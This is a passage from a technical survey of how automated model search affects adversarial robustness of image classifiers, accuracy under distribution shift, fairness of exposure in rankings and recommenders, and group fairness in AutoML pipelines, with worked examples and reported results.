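The searched networks have higher clean accuracy, and most of them are also more robust to FGSM, a weak attack. Under PGD, which is stronger, the order reverses, and the network with the highest clean accuracy does worst. Someone who tested only FGSM would have concluded that searching for accuracy also improves robustness.

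On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Devaguptapu and colleagues report that hand-designed networks are more robust than searched ones under every attack. That claim depends on one design, the DenseNet. Under PGD, DenseNet-169 keeps 10.5% accuracy and ProxylessNAS keeps 6.5% (counting an answer as right if it is among the network's top five guesses), but ProxylessNAS beats both ResNets. The paper separately treats EfficientNets, which are enlarged versions of a network found by search. The best of them keeps 17%, more than any hand-designed network in the comparison.

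The comparison also mixes the effect of the search with other differences between the two groups, including how and for how long each network was trained. An experiment by Devaguptapu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the search. They built networks from random cells in the DARTS search space and trained them with the DARTS recipe. These networks averaged 95.6% clean accuracy and 14.5% accuracy under PGD. DARTS and two of its successors, which choose cells for accuracy, reach about 97% clean accuracy but only 7% to 10% under PGD. The search therefore raised clean accuracy by about 1.5 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by 5 to 7 points.

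The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only four random networks, which varied widely and were somewhat smaller. The clean searches on NAS-Bench-201 showed no such decline, but the attacks there were much weaker and the candidates were different. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the search methods cause the loss, not the space of possible networks. Their figures only partly support this, because the random networks still do worse under PGD than every hand-designed network in the study. The search cannot explain that remaining gap, which must come from the space or the training.

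### Putting robustness in the score

*Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) presents ARNAS, a method that searches for clean accuracy and adversarial robustness together. It tries to reduce two losses (measures of error), one on clean images and one on attacked images. A common approach, gradient descent on a weighted sum of the two, can lower the sum while raising one of the losses.

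Suppose the search can adjust two numbers in the architecture. The gradient of the clean loss is (4, 1) and the gradient of the adversarial loss is (−1, 1). Their sum is (3, 2), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the clean loss but raises the adversarial loss, because (−1, 1)·(3, 2) = −1. ARNAS instead takes the shortest vector that lies between the two gradients. With *g* for the clean gradient and *h* for the adversarial one (scaled by a constant), it chooses the γ between 0 and 1 that minimizes

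$$\lVert \gamma\, g + (1-\gamma)\, h\rVert^2 .$$

Here γ = 0.2 gives the vector (0, 1). A small step in the opposite direction, called the common descent direction, lowers both losses by the same amount. If the shortest vector has length zero, no small step improves both losses, and the search stops. It can stop in a non-convex part of the Pareto front, where a fixed weighted sum would not settle, but the method does not ensure that it stops at the balance people want.

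Ou and colleagues also trained every network on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the ARNAS network reached 85.9% clean accuracy and 52.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The hand-designed DenseNet-121 reached 86.0% and 47.5%, and P-DARTS, a successor to DARTS whose search ignores robustness, reached 85.4% and 48.5%. Adversarial training thus removed the disadvantage of searched networks on CIFAR-10 even without a search for robustness.

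On harder images, the evidence for ARNAS's robustness is weaker than Ou and colleagues suggest. They write that their result breaks the prejudice that searched networks lose their robustness as tasks grow harder. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ARNAS has the highest clean accuracy (54.2%, against 52.1% for the hand-designed WideResNet) and the highest accuracy under FGSM (50.0% against 27.8%). But under PGD, a stronger attack, it scores 21.5%, below both the WideResNet (24.8%) and P-DARTS (22.7%). Elsewhere in the paper, they conclude that a rival network with excellent FGSM results but poor results under stronger attacks was not really robust. By that standard, ARNAS's robustness on Tiny-ImageNet is doubtful too.

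ARNAS's score also leaves out computation. Its network needs 1.27 billion arithmetic operations per image, 2.3 times as many as DARTS. Ou and colleagues attribute this to the way they distribute filters through the network. Changing that distribution raised clean accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9% and accuracy under PGD from 52.4% to 55.9%. Replacing fixed weights with the common descent direction added only 0.9 points of clean accuracy. More of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra computation than from the way the search combined its two goals.

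A fixed weight can also do fairly well. *Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) added a fixed-weight term for how much an attack changes a network's output. After adversarial training, its network had slightly higher clean accuracy than ARNAS (86.3% versus 85.9%) but lower accuracy under PGD attack (52.7% versus 55.9%).

All these experiments predate 2025 and use small networks. *HERCULES*, a survey of architecture search published in 2026, points to a newer benchmark that covers adversarially trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, which the 2023 dataset lacks. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) evolved networks with a score that combines clean accuracy with accuracy under FGSM, and used only ordinary training during the search. After longer training, the best network reached 93% clean accuracy and 47% under FGSM, and adversarial training then brought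 it to about 40% under AutoAttack. ResNet-18, a standard hand-designed network, reached 93% clean accuracy and 52% under FGSM in the tests by Devaguptapu and colleagues, and 43% under AutoAttack after adversarial training by Ou and colleagues. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the search improved on ResNet-18.

Valentim and colleagues used FGSM because they expected stronger attacks to reduce every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, which would leave the search unable to rank them. A smaller ε might solve that problem while keeping the stronger attack. At ε = 1/255, accuracy under APGD still varies widely across the networks in NAS-Bench-201. The best network reaches 54%, while the winners of the clean searches reach about 18%.

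Valentim and colleagues also found that evolution sometimes produced networks that scored well without being useful. The score was a harmonic mean of clean and adversarial accuracy, with adversarial accuracy measured only on images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. A network that labels everything "cat" gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right, and an attack is unlikely to change those answers. If the two accuracies have equal weight, that network scores about 0.18, while a useful network with 80% clean accuracy that keeps 5% of its correct answers under attack scores only 0.09. The researchers therefore penalized any network that put more than 90% of images in one class.

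### New photographs

Searching for higher accuracy usually also improves accuracy on data that has shifted naturally. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models, from nearest-neighbor methods to modern networks, and compared their accuracy on the original test data and on new data. The models fell close to a straight line when both accuracies were plotted on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations (84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). The line explained 99.5% of the variation for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on freshly collected photographs, and 98.4% for 162 models of satellite images tested on later years and on the worst-performing region.

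Accuracy on the new data was lower than clean accuracy, but the two rose together along a line. Changing hyperparameters, training time or the amount of data only moved a model along that line. A search over these choices that raises clean accuracy would therefore also raise accuracy on the new data, even if the search doesn't measure it.

A simple model explains why an attacker can break this relation when a natural shift does not. Let each image be a list of *d* numbers. Images of two classes scatter around two opposite centers with standard deviation σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ tells them apart. The shift multiplies the distance between the centers by α and the scatter by γ, and also pushes each center a distance β, the two in opposite directions along a line Δ. Working out the classifier's accuracy before and after gives

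$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cos(\theta,\Delta),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit scale and the cosine measures how far θ and Δ point the same way. The first term is the straight line. The second differs between classifiers, but if Δ has nothing to do with the classifier it is tiny, because two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which makes the typical cosine about 0.018. An attacker who knows θ can choose Δ to point exactly the other way, with a cosine of −1, which is about 55 times as large.

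For FGSM, the same algebra subtracts ε/σ times the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of θ. That ratio is 1 for a classifier that relies on a single pixel value and about 55 for one that weighs them all equally. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can lose very different amounts under attack, and a score based only on clean accuracy does not distinguish them. Real networks are not linear, so this is an explanation of the pattern and does not predict how much any one network will lose.

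Miller and colleagues also documented exceptions to the linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on changed data. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. On corrupted images, the linear fit explained 99% of the variation in accuracy for fog but only 44% for random pixel noise. When they followed their theory and gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images, the figure rose to 93%.

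The straight lines also span models from very weak to very strong, whereas the leading candidates in a search are usually close in accuracy. This may be why Jung and colleagues found that rankings of networks under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, even though average accuracy on corrupted inputs rose with clean accuracy.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) again finds that ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift are correlated. Similarly, *ConceptScope* (2025) reports that, of 34 ImageNet models, those that did better on objects in common settings also tended to do better on the same kinds of object in rare ones. However, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks show this correlation because they leave misleading shortcuts intact. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical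 AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognize cows by the grass around them, which raises accuracy on new photographs too, as long as the cows are still standing on grass. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes such a shortcut, and the correlation disappears when those conditions hold.

Higher clean accuracy can even go with lower accuracy on shifted images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of images in widely used benchmarks on which more accurate models do worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the shifted test images. Because their method looks specifically for such groups, the result does not show how often a team's own new data will resemble one. But a search for accuracy can raise the average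 while lowering accuracy on a large group of images.

Another exception concerns data pooled from several sources, such as hospitals, when the mix of labels from each source changes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) finds that a model's accuracy on its worst-served group before the change was a poor predictor of its worst-group accuracy afterwards, though the comparison covers only five training runs. The accuracy afterwards did depend closely on how much the mix had changed, so a team can estimate it by testing on artificially altered mixes.

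A team with unlabeled new data can also check whether the line holds before relying on it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a check based on how often pairs of models give the same answer on the old data and on the new. If the two rates fall on a straight line across pairs, accuracy should too, and the team can choose the model with the highest ordinary accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that shortcuts bend the lines for both accuracy and agreement, and that agreement then lies above accuracy. A bend in the agreement rates is therefore a reason to label some of the new data, because an accuracy estimate based on agreement would probably be too high.

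## Rankings sorted by relevance, and the exposure of the items

In a classifier, robustness can rise along with accuracy. A similar side benefit is less likely in rankings, because the items share a fixed amount of attention. People look mostly at the first few results, so the attention one item gains comes from the others. If the items are job applicants, holiday flats or songs, that attention helps decide who gets an interview or a sale. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) shows what happens to the items when a ranking serves only its readers, and how to limit the effect.

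Exposure here is a measure of attention that depends only on an item's position. Position *j* has an exposure of 1/log(1 + *j*), the same discount that nDCG applies to relevance. With base-2 logarithms, the first six positions receive 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36.

### Why sorting wins

The relevance $u_i$ of item *i* is the probability that a user who makes this query will find it relevant, and $v_j$ is the exposure of position *j*. The utility of a ranking is the sum, over all positions, of $v_j$ times the relevance of the item placed there. DCG, which is nDCG before normalization, has this form. So does the expected number of relevant items among the first *k*, where $v_j$ is 1 for the first *k* positions and 0 for the rest.

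Suppose a ranking has an item with relevance 0.6 at position 1, which gets exposure 1, and an item with relevance 0.8 at position 2, which gets exposure 0.63. Swapping them adds (0.8 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.63) = 0.07 to the utility. Swapping any pair in the wrong order also raises utility, as long as the higher position gets more exposure, so no ranking has higher utility than the one sorted by relevance. Researchers in information retrieval have known this since the 1970s as the Probability Ranking Principle. It doesn't hold for measures that reward variety, in which a second, similar result adds less than the first.

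An automated search that rewards any of these utilities will therefore favor models that sort items by relevance as accurately as possible. Each item's exposure then depends only on its place in the order, regardless of how large the differences in relevance are. Singh and Joachims give the example of six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevances of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and three women have 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. Sorting puts the men in the first three places.

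| Ranking | Men's average exposure | Women's average exposure | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 0.71 | 0.39 | 2.647 |
| Alternating, a man always first | 0.63 | 0.47 | 2.643 |
| Alternating, a coin toss decides who is first | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2.636 |
| Sorted in reverse | 0.39 | 0.71 | 2.607 |

A difference of 0.03 in average relevance produces a gap of 0.32 in average exposure, so the women get 45% less exposure than the men. Even the worst possible order would reduce employers' utility by only 1.5%. The possible rankings therefore have nearly the same headline score, but a search keeps the highest-scoring one however small the margin.

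A more accurate predictor does not close the gap in exposure, because the women still rank last when every relevance is known exactly, and it can even widen the gap. If a poor model's errors were large enough to shuffle these six people at random, men and women would each have an average exposure of 0.55 over many searches. As the errors shrink, the averages move toward 0.71 for men and 0.39 for women.

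The size of the gap also depends on the assumed exposure curve. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reviews several, including one with a "patience" parameter, the probability that a user goes on to the next item. The men would get about twice the women's exposure with a patience of 0.8, much as with the logarithmic curve, and eight times as much with a patience of 0.5. A platform that uses the wrong curve to balance exposure has not balanced what its users see, so Singh and Joachims suggest estimating the curve by experiment.

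### A lottery over rankings

No single order of the six applicants gives both groups exactly the same exposure. But if the platform may show different orders to different employers, it can give both groups the same average exposure. Six applicants have 720 possible orders and fifteen have more than a trillion, so assigning a probability to each order directly soon becomes impractical.

Singh and Joachims avoid this by working with a square table *P*, in which $P_{ij}$ is the probability that item *i* appears at position *j*. Each item takes one position and each position holds one item, so every row and column sums to 1, which makes *P* a doubly stochastic matrix. For six applicants it has 36 entries. The expected exposure of item *i* is $\sum_j P_{ij}v_j$, and the expected utility is $\sum_i\sum_j u_iP_{ij}v_j$. Both are linear in *P*, meaning they are sums of its entries with fixed weights.

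Equal average exposure for two groups *A* and *B* is then a linear condition as well. Give each item in *A* the number $f_i = 1/|A|$ and each item in *B* the number $f_i = -1/|B|$, where the bars denote group size. The whole problem becomes

$$\max_P\; u^{\top}Pv \quad\text{subject to}\quad f^{\top}Pv=0,\quad \text{rows and columns of } P \text{ sum to } 1,\quad P_{ij}\ge 0.$$

This is a linear program, so standard software can find the exact optimum. To turn the solution into actual rankings, Singh and Joachims use Birkhoff and von Neumann's theorem that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of tables that each describe one order. One of these orders is then drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities. For *n* items, the draw needs at most (*n* − 1)² + 1 orders. They advise tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a query sees the same list.

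Two items are few enough to solve by hand. Let their relevances be 0.8 and 0.6, and let *p* be the probability that the first one is on top. Then

$$P=\begin{pmatrix} p & 1-p\\ 1-p & p\end{pmatrix},$$

the first item's exposure is 0.631 + 0.369*p*, the second's is 1 − 0.369*p*, and the utility is 1.105 + 0.074*p*. Without a constraint, the best choice is *p* = 1, which sorts the items and yields 1.179. Equal exposure requires *p* = 0.5, which lowers utility to 1.142, a loss of 3.1%. The lottery is a fair coin.

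The six applicants are closer in relevance, and balancing exposure between their groups lowers DCG less. Singh and Joachims report a fall from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. They use natural logarithms, so their figures are 1.44 times those in the table. The coin toss in the third row is one optimal lottery, but it is fair only between the groups. The first man receives an average exposure of 0.82 and the third man 0.37, although their relevances differ by only 0.02. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that the same steep drop in exposure remains within each group, and note that their method also accepts groups with a single member.

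Applying the constraint also requires knowing who belongs to which group. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) uses the same tables of probabilities for systems that lack this information when they rank.

### The price of a limit

Constrained optimization gives each limit a multiplier, also called its shadow price, which is the utility gained per unit that the limit is relaxed. Suppose the platform tolerates a gap of at most *c* between the groups' average exposures. For the six applicants, the multiplier is 0.045 at *c* = 0, so allowing a gap of 0.1 would raise utility by 0.0045, or less than 0.2%. If *c* is above 0.32, even the sorted ranking meets the limit, so the multiplier is zero.

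The multiplier also works as an adjustment to the scores. If we subtract 0.045 times the exposure gap from the utility and collect the terms for each applicant, every man's relevance falls by 0.045/3 = 0.015 and every woman's rises by the same amount. The men and the women then have the same adjusted scores of 0.805, 0.795 and 0.785. Sorting by these scores leaves three ties, which the coin toss breaks. A slightly smaller adjustment puts the man first in every pair, and a slightly larger one puts the woman first. A weighted sum of utility and equality can therefore come close to the right adjustment and still miss equal exposure, whereas a constraint requires equal exposure directly and the solver finds the adjustment.

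Utility falls faster as the limit on the exposure gap tightens. Starting from the sorted ranking, the first reductions in the gap lower utility by 0.015 per unit, because they exchange the third man and the first woman, who differ in relevance by only 0.01. The last reductions lower it by 0.045 per unit. A platform unwilling to accept the loss from full equality can often remove part of the gap with little loss.

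### Equal exposure and earned exposure

The equal-exposure constraint does not depend on relevance. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would produce the same lottery as before, with an unsuitable applicant in every second place, and utility would fall by 21%.

Singh and Joachims therefore offer a second constraint, which makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance. In the original example, it sets average exposure at 0.56 for the men and 0.54 for the women. In the two-item case, the exposures must have a ratio of 4 to 3, which gives *p* = 0.82 and reduces utility by 1.2% instead of 3.1%. On a set of news articles from two sources, the sorted ranking already nearly met this constraint, so enforcing it had very little effect on DCG.

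Making exposure proportional to relevance is sometimes impossible. If the men's relevance is around 0.81 and the women's around 0.02, the men would need about forty times the women's exposure, but even the ranking sorted by relevance gives them only 1.8 times as much. Singh and Joachims propose adding more items to the list, which widens the range of possible exposures.

Proportional exposure also relies on measured relevance without correcting it for bias. Singh and Joachims note in a footnote that the women's small disadvantage might come from 3% of employers being biased against them. A constraint based on measured relevance would pass that bias on, though without magnifying it as sorting does. And it is unclear why exposure should be proportional to relevance rather than to its square, an objection Saito and Joachims later raised in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022).

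A third constraint, from Singh and Joachims, requires each group's average clicks to be proportional to its average relevance. If people click on what they both see and find relevant, an item's expected clicks are its exposure times its relevance. Applied to single items, the constraint therefore requires every item to have the same exposure, which a random order achieves without using relevance.

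### One ranking or all of them

Personalized systems rank the same items for many users, so exposure can be made fair within each ranking or only in total across them. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this choice can matter. For example, a system might recommend one of ten songs to each of ten users. Each user has a different favorite, worth 1 to them, and values every other song at 1/9. Recommending the favorites gives every user a utility of 1 and every song exactly one listener, so total exposure is already equal.

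If exposure must be equal within each user's own ranking, every user gets every song with probability 1/10, and utility falls to 1/10 + 9 × 1/10 × 1/9 = 0.2. Each song still has one expected listener, so users lose 80% of their utility without any song gaining exposure. If exposure within each ranking is instead proportional to relevance, users lose less, but still nearly half.

Constraining total exposure instead has a different flaw, because a platform can meet its quota by showing an item to people who don't want it. Saito and Joachims give the example of a job site that could give both sexes all the exposure they are due while showing men for well-paid posts and women for badly paid ones. They argue that what matters is an item's impact, such as the number of interested people who see it.

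In the paper's smallest example, two users each see one of two items. The first user finds the items relevant with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, and the second with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. An item's impact is the expected number of users who see it and find it relevant.

| Policy | Impact of item 1 | Impact of item 2 | Total, which is also user utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
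| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Largest product of impacts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Item 2 accounts for 0.7 of the total relevance of 2.0, so the proportional rule gives it 0.7 views out of the two available. A random order would give it one view, so the item does worse under the fairness constraint than it would if the platform simply shuffled the items. Saito and Joachims prove that such losses can grow with the market. In some cases, an item's impact relative to random order shrinks in proportion to one over the number of items. In their simulations with the strongest popularity bias, 40% of items had at least 10% less impact under the proportional rule than under random order, compared with 80% of items under plain sorting.

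Their alternative, in the table's last row, maximizes the product of all the impacts. A single item with no impact would make the product zero, so the policy can't leave any item out entirely. In the simulations, almost no item was clearly worse off under this policy than under random order. The policy gave users less utility than the proportional rule did, especially when a few items were very popular. A version that gave more weight to relevant items came within about 4% of the proportional rule's utility.

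Do and colleagues also replace the constraint with a sum in which a gain counts for less the better off the item or user already is. They construct markets where penalizing departures from proportional exposure gives users lower utility and items less equal exposure than their method does. In experiments on music data, their method had the better trade-off when inequality was measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when all items get equal exposure and approaches 1 when one item gets everything. A rival method that directly penalized the standard deviation of exposure did better when inequality was measured by that standard deviation.

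### Queries that come back

The lottery equalizes exposure only on average, and the linear program becomes slow for long lists. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (Kletti, Renders and Loiseau, 2022) addresses both problems for queries that many people repeat. It replaces the table of probabilities with a list of exposures, one number per item. Each possible order of the items gives one such list, which can be treated as a point. The expohedron is the shape with those points as corners, and it contains every average exposure that a lottery can produce. For two items it is a line segment, and for three it is a hexagon.

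The method starts at the target, for instance exposure proportional to relevance, and moves in the direction that raises utility fastest. When it reaches a face of the solid, it continues along that face, repeating this until it reaches the corner where the items are sorted by relevance. The path is the whole Pareto front between utility and closeness to the target, whereas the linear program yields only the fair end. A lottery over at most *n* orders can produce any point on the path. For 100 items, that means at most 100 orders, compared with up to 9,802 for the older method.

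On a standard web-search dataset, the linear program and its decomposition together took about 31 seconds per query on a laptop. Kletti and colleagues computed the full Pareto front and a lottery over rankings in about 0.6 seconds. They also replaced the random draw with a fixed schedule, which brought exposure to its target faster. If two rankings should appear equally often, ten random draws split evenly only about a quarter of the time, but alternating the rankings always gives five of each. A simpler method, which gives a bonus to items that have fallen behind on exposure, reached the target faster still and came very close to the Pareto front, though it isn't guaranteed to do so.

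All this assumes that the ranking is repeated. When an employer fills one post from one list, the lower-ranked applicants get no second chance, whatever their average exposure across other employers. The original method also treats items individually. *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (Mai, Le and colleagues, 2024) extends it to groups and approximates the Pareto front to save time.

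### Recommenders tuned for accuracy

In *Provider Fairness and Beyond-Accuracy Trade-offs in Recommender Systems*, Karimi, Rahmani and colleagues (2023) measured which items get recommended when nothing controls exposure. They trained two older recommenders (PF and WMF) and two neural ones (NeuMF and VAECF) on four datasets, and defined popular items as the 20% with the most interactions. The table shows the share of all top-ten recommendations that were popular items, with nDCG in brackets.

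| Dataset | PF | WMF | NeuMF | VAECF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epinions (reviews) | 83% (0.032) | 94% (0.024) | 99% (0.045) | 92% (0.044) |
| BookCrossing (books) | 52% (0.011) | 17% (0.006) | 100% (0.017) | 82% (0.021) |
| Gowalla (places) | 70% (0.059) | 58% (0.034) | 92% (0.056) | 71% (0.065) |
| Last.fm (music) | 69% (0.037) | 45% (0.032) | 99% (0.042) | 78% (0.056) |

A search that kept the model with the highest nDCG would choose NeuMF on the first dataset and VAECF on the other three, and popular items would get between 71% and 99% of the places. On three of the four datasets, the least accurate model also favored popular items least. But the relation is loose, since NeuMF favors popular items most on all four datasets and is the most accurate on only one. Favoring popular items is also partly justified, because many people want them.

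Karimi and colleagues then re-ranked the results by a weighted sum of predicted scores and a fairness term. For VAECF on Last.fm, this cut the popular items' share from 78% to 38% with no loss of nDCG. On Gowalla, it cut the share from 71% to 29%, and nDCG fell by 13%. For WMF on Last.fm, the popular items disappeared. This happened because the re-ranking minimizes the fairness term, which is the number of places for popular items minus the number for the rest. The term is zero when the two groups have equal places, but excluding popular items lowers it further, to a negative value. Requiring the difference to be zero would have kept the groups equal.

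Newer systems show the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In *Breaking User-Centric Agency* (2026), which studies recommenders built from language-model agents, changing one setting raised nDCG from 0.434 to 0.499 and a measure of unfairness from 0.105 to 0.159. The researchers kept the most accurate and least fair value because stronger intervention at the top of the list did more harm than good on their sparse data. Two other settings improved fairness while lowering nDCG by less than 0.3%. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) varied the weight on accuracy over five orders of magnitude. As the weight rose, accuracy improved and exposure became less equal, until both leveled off because the fairness step no longer had any effect.

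### LinkedIn's talent search

The best evidence from a live system comes from LinkedIn, where recruiters search for people to contact. A model ranked members by the likelihood of a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a step that LinkedIn added after the model's ranking. For each query, the system calculates the share of women and men among all members who meet the recruiter's criteria, then builds the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its share of the first *k* places, rounded down, the next place goes to that gender's highest-scoring remaining member. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining member whose gender has not reached its share, rounded up.

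LinkedIn tested the new ranking for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom received it. The proportion of queries with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The worse-represented gender typically fell about 23% short of its due share of the first 100 places in the old ranking and about 1% short in the new one. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that members answered favorably each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then switched all recruiters to the new ranking.

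Small differences in score between neighboring members would explain why the change had so little effect on messages, as with the six applicants. But messages are an early stage of recruitment, and Geyik and colleagues do not report how the change affected hires. The rule also counts places rather than exposure. For the six applicants, with equal numbers of qualified men and women, it always produces the alternating list with a man first. The list is as balanced as whole numbers allow at every cutoff from the top, yet the men's average exposure is 0.63 and the women's is 0.47. The rule removes about half of the original gap, and tossing a coin each time to decide whether a man or a woman goes first would remove the rest on average.

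### When exposure feeds on itself

A recommender learns from clicks on the items it has shown, so an item's exposure now affects its relevance later. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, some of them at LinkedIn, simulated this for a social network that suggests new contacts in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022). The network had 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group, and the simulation ran for 2,500 steps. A suggestion was more likely to succeed if the user already had a large network, if the two people shared contacts, and if they were alike.

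Akpinar and colleagues ran the simulation without intervention, with equal average exposure for both groups in every list, and with a rule that equalized the expected success of suggestions. In all three cases, the two groups' average network sizes diverged. Even with equal exposure, the groups were accepted at different rates, and each accepted contact made the next one more likely. They call this an "illusion of fairness", because every list passed its fairness test while the inequality the test was meant to prevent kept growing.

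This is a simulation with assumed rules of behavior, and feedback can also help. Akpinar and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of music recommendation in which re-ranking in favor of female artists led the underlying system to recommend them more on its own. The direction of the effect seems to depend on whether extra exposure brings enough clicks to change what the model learns. A team can find out only by following outcomes over time. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) describes a similar practice at LinkedIn for product changes in general, in which the company measured how every experiment it had run in a year affected inequality between users.

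Several papers question whether exposure is the right thing to protect. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) treats it as a proxy for providers' income and proposes modeling income directly, since income doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to exposure. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) points out that providers have different needs. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), which covers platforms that match users with one another, argues that users don't stay merely because their exposure meets a fair target. Fair exposure helps a platform keep its less popular users only when it happens to coincide with what they need to stay.

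## Pipelines built by AutoML, and fairness between groups

Unlike exposure in a ranking, accuracy can increase for every group at once. A model that decides on loans can also become more accurate for one group and less accurate for another, and a search for overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these outcomes if the overall gain is the same. Some AutoML systems therefore measure how a model treats different groups as well as its overall accuracy.

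### Three measures of group fairness

Suppose a model decides on 200 loan applications, 100 from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and in group B, 30 would.

| Group | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| B | 27 | 3 | 14 | 56 |

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group. This model approves 62% of group A and 41% of group B, a gap of 21 points. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay (the true positive rate), and it approves 90% of them in both. Equalized odds also requires the same approval rate among those who would default (the false positive rate), which is 20% in both groups. The model therefore satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but violates demographic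 parity.

Better predictions would not remove the conflict, because a perfect model would approve 60% of A and 30% of B. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that a perfect predictor cannot satisfy demographic parity when the true outcomes differ between groups. The lender could close the gap by approving 21 more people in B, but at least 18 of them would default, since only three of those it had refused would repay. It could instead refuse 21 more people in A, but at least 13 of them would have repaid, and nobody in B would be better off.

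### A search with fairness in the score

Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, compared two versions of one AutoML system, EDCA, that builds whole pipelines. A genetic algorithm with a population of 25 chooses which rows and columns of the data to keep, how to transform them, which model to train and with what settings. The baseline version minimizes a performance error that combines the true positive rate with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a correlation between predictions and true labels. The fairness-aware version minimizes

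$$0.8\times\text{performance error}+0.2\times\text{unfairness}.$$

Simões and Correia measured unfairness as the average of the demographic parity gap, the equalized odds gap and ABROCA, which is the area between the ROC curves of different groups. A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the model's cut-off for a "yes" varies. They compared groups defined by every combination of the sensitive attributes, such as young Black women, and took the difference between the highest and lowest values.

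Simões and Correia used three standard datasets: Adult, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, a dataset of credit-card defaults, and a dataset of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. Each search lasted 30 minutes. With five splits of the data and 30 random seeds, each version produced 150 pipelines per dataset, which they tested on held-out data.

They report that the fairness-aware version had 9.4% lower predictive performance and 14.5% better fairness on average, and used 35.7% less data. These are relative changes, not percentage points, and they vary widely between datasets. In the first three rows below, a decrease is an improvement.

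| Change from the baseline | Adult | Credit card | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | −4.2% | −30.3% | −28.5% |
| Equalized odds gap | −1.4% | −25.6% | −13.3% |
| ABROCA | +7.6% | −3.8% | +5.1% |
| MCC | −3.8% | −20.4% | −11.8% |
| True positive rate | −4.9% | −28.6% | −19.0% |

The two headline averages don't match the published results for each dataset. Averaging those results over all three fairness measures and all four performance measures (two are not shown here) gives a fairness gain of 10.5% and a performance loss of 11.5%. Both figures are about 20% on the credit-card data and about 12% on the bank data. On Adult, fairness did not improve on average, and performance fell by 3%.

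Canceling 29% of the positive predictions from the baseline's credit-card pipelines at random would have done about as well on the first two measures. Every group's rates would fall by about 29%, and so would the gaps between them. The fairness-aware search reduced those gaps by 30% and 26%, with the same loss in true positives. By a rough calculation, random cancellation would lower MCC from 0.40 to 0.33, and the fairness-aware pipelines scored 0.32. On the bank data, canceling 19% would reduce both gaps by 19%, while the search reduced them by 28% and 13%. Simões and Correia included the true positive rate in the score because a pipeline that predicts "no" for everyone is perfectly fair and useless, but their search seems to have moved partway toward such a pipeline.

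The fairness-aware pipelines did worse than the baseline even on the score they were meant to optimize. The published averages imply a held-out score of about 0.55 on the credit-card data, against 0.52 for the baseline, where lower is better. The baseline also scored better on the other two datasets. The fairness gains on the selection data may have been partly noise. Alternatively, the weights may have been the other way round, since a weight of 0.8 on fairness would fit the results better.

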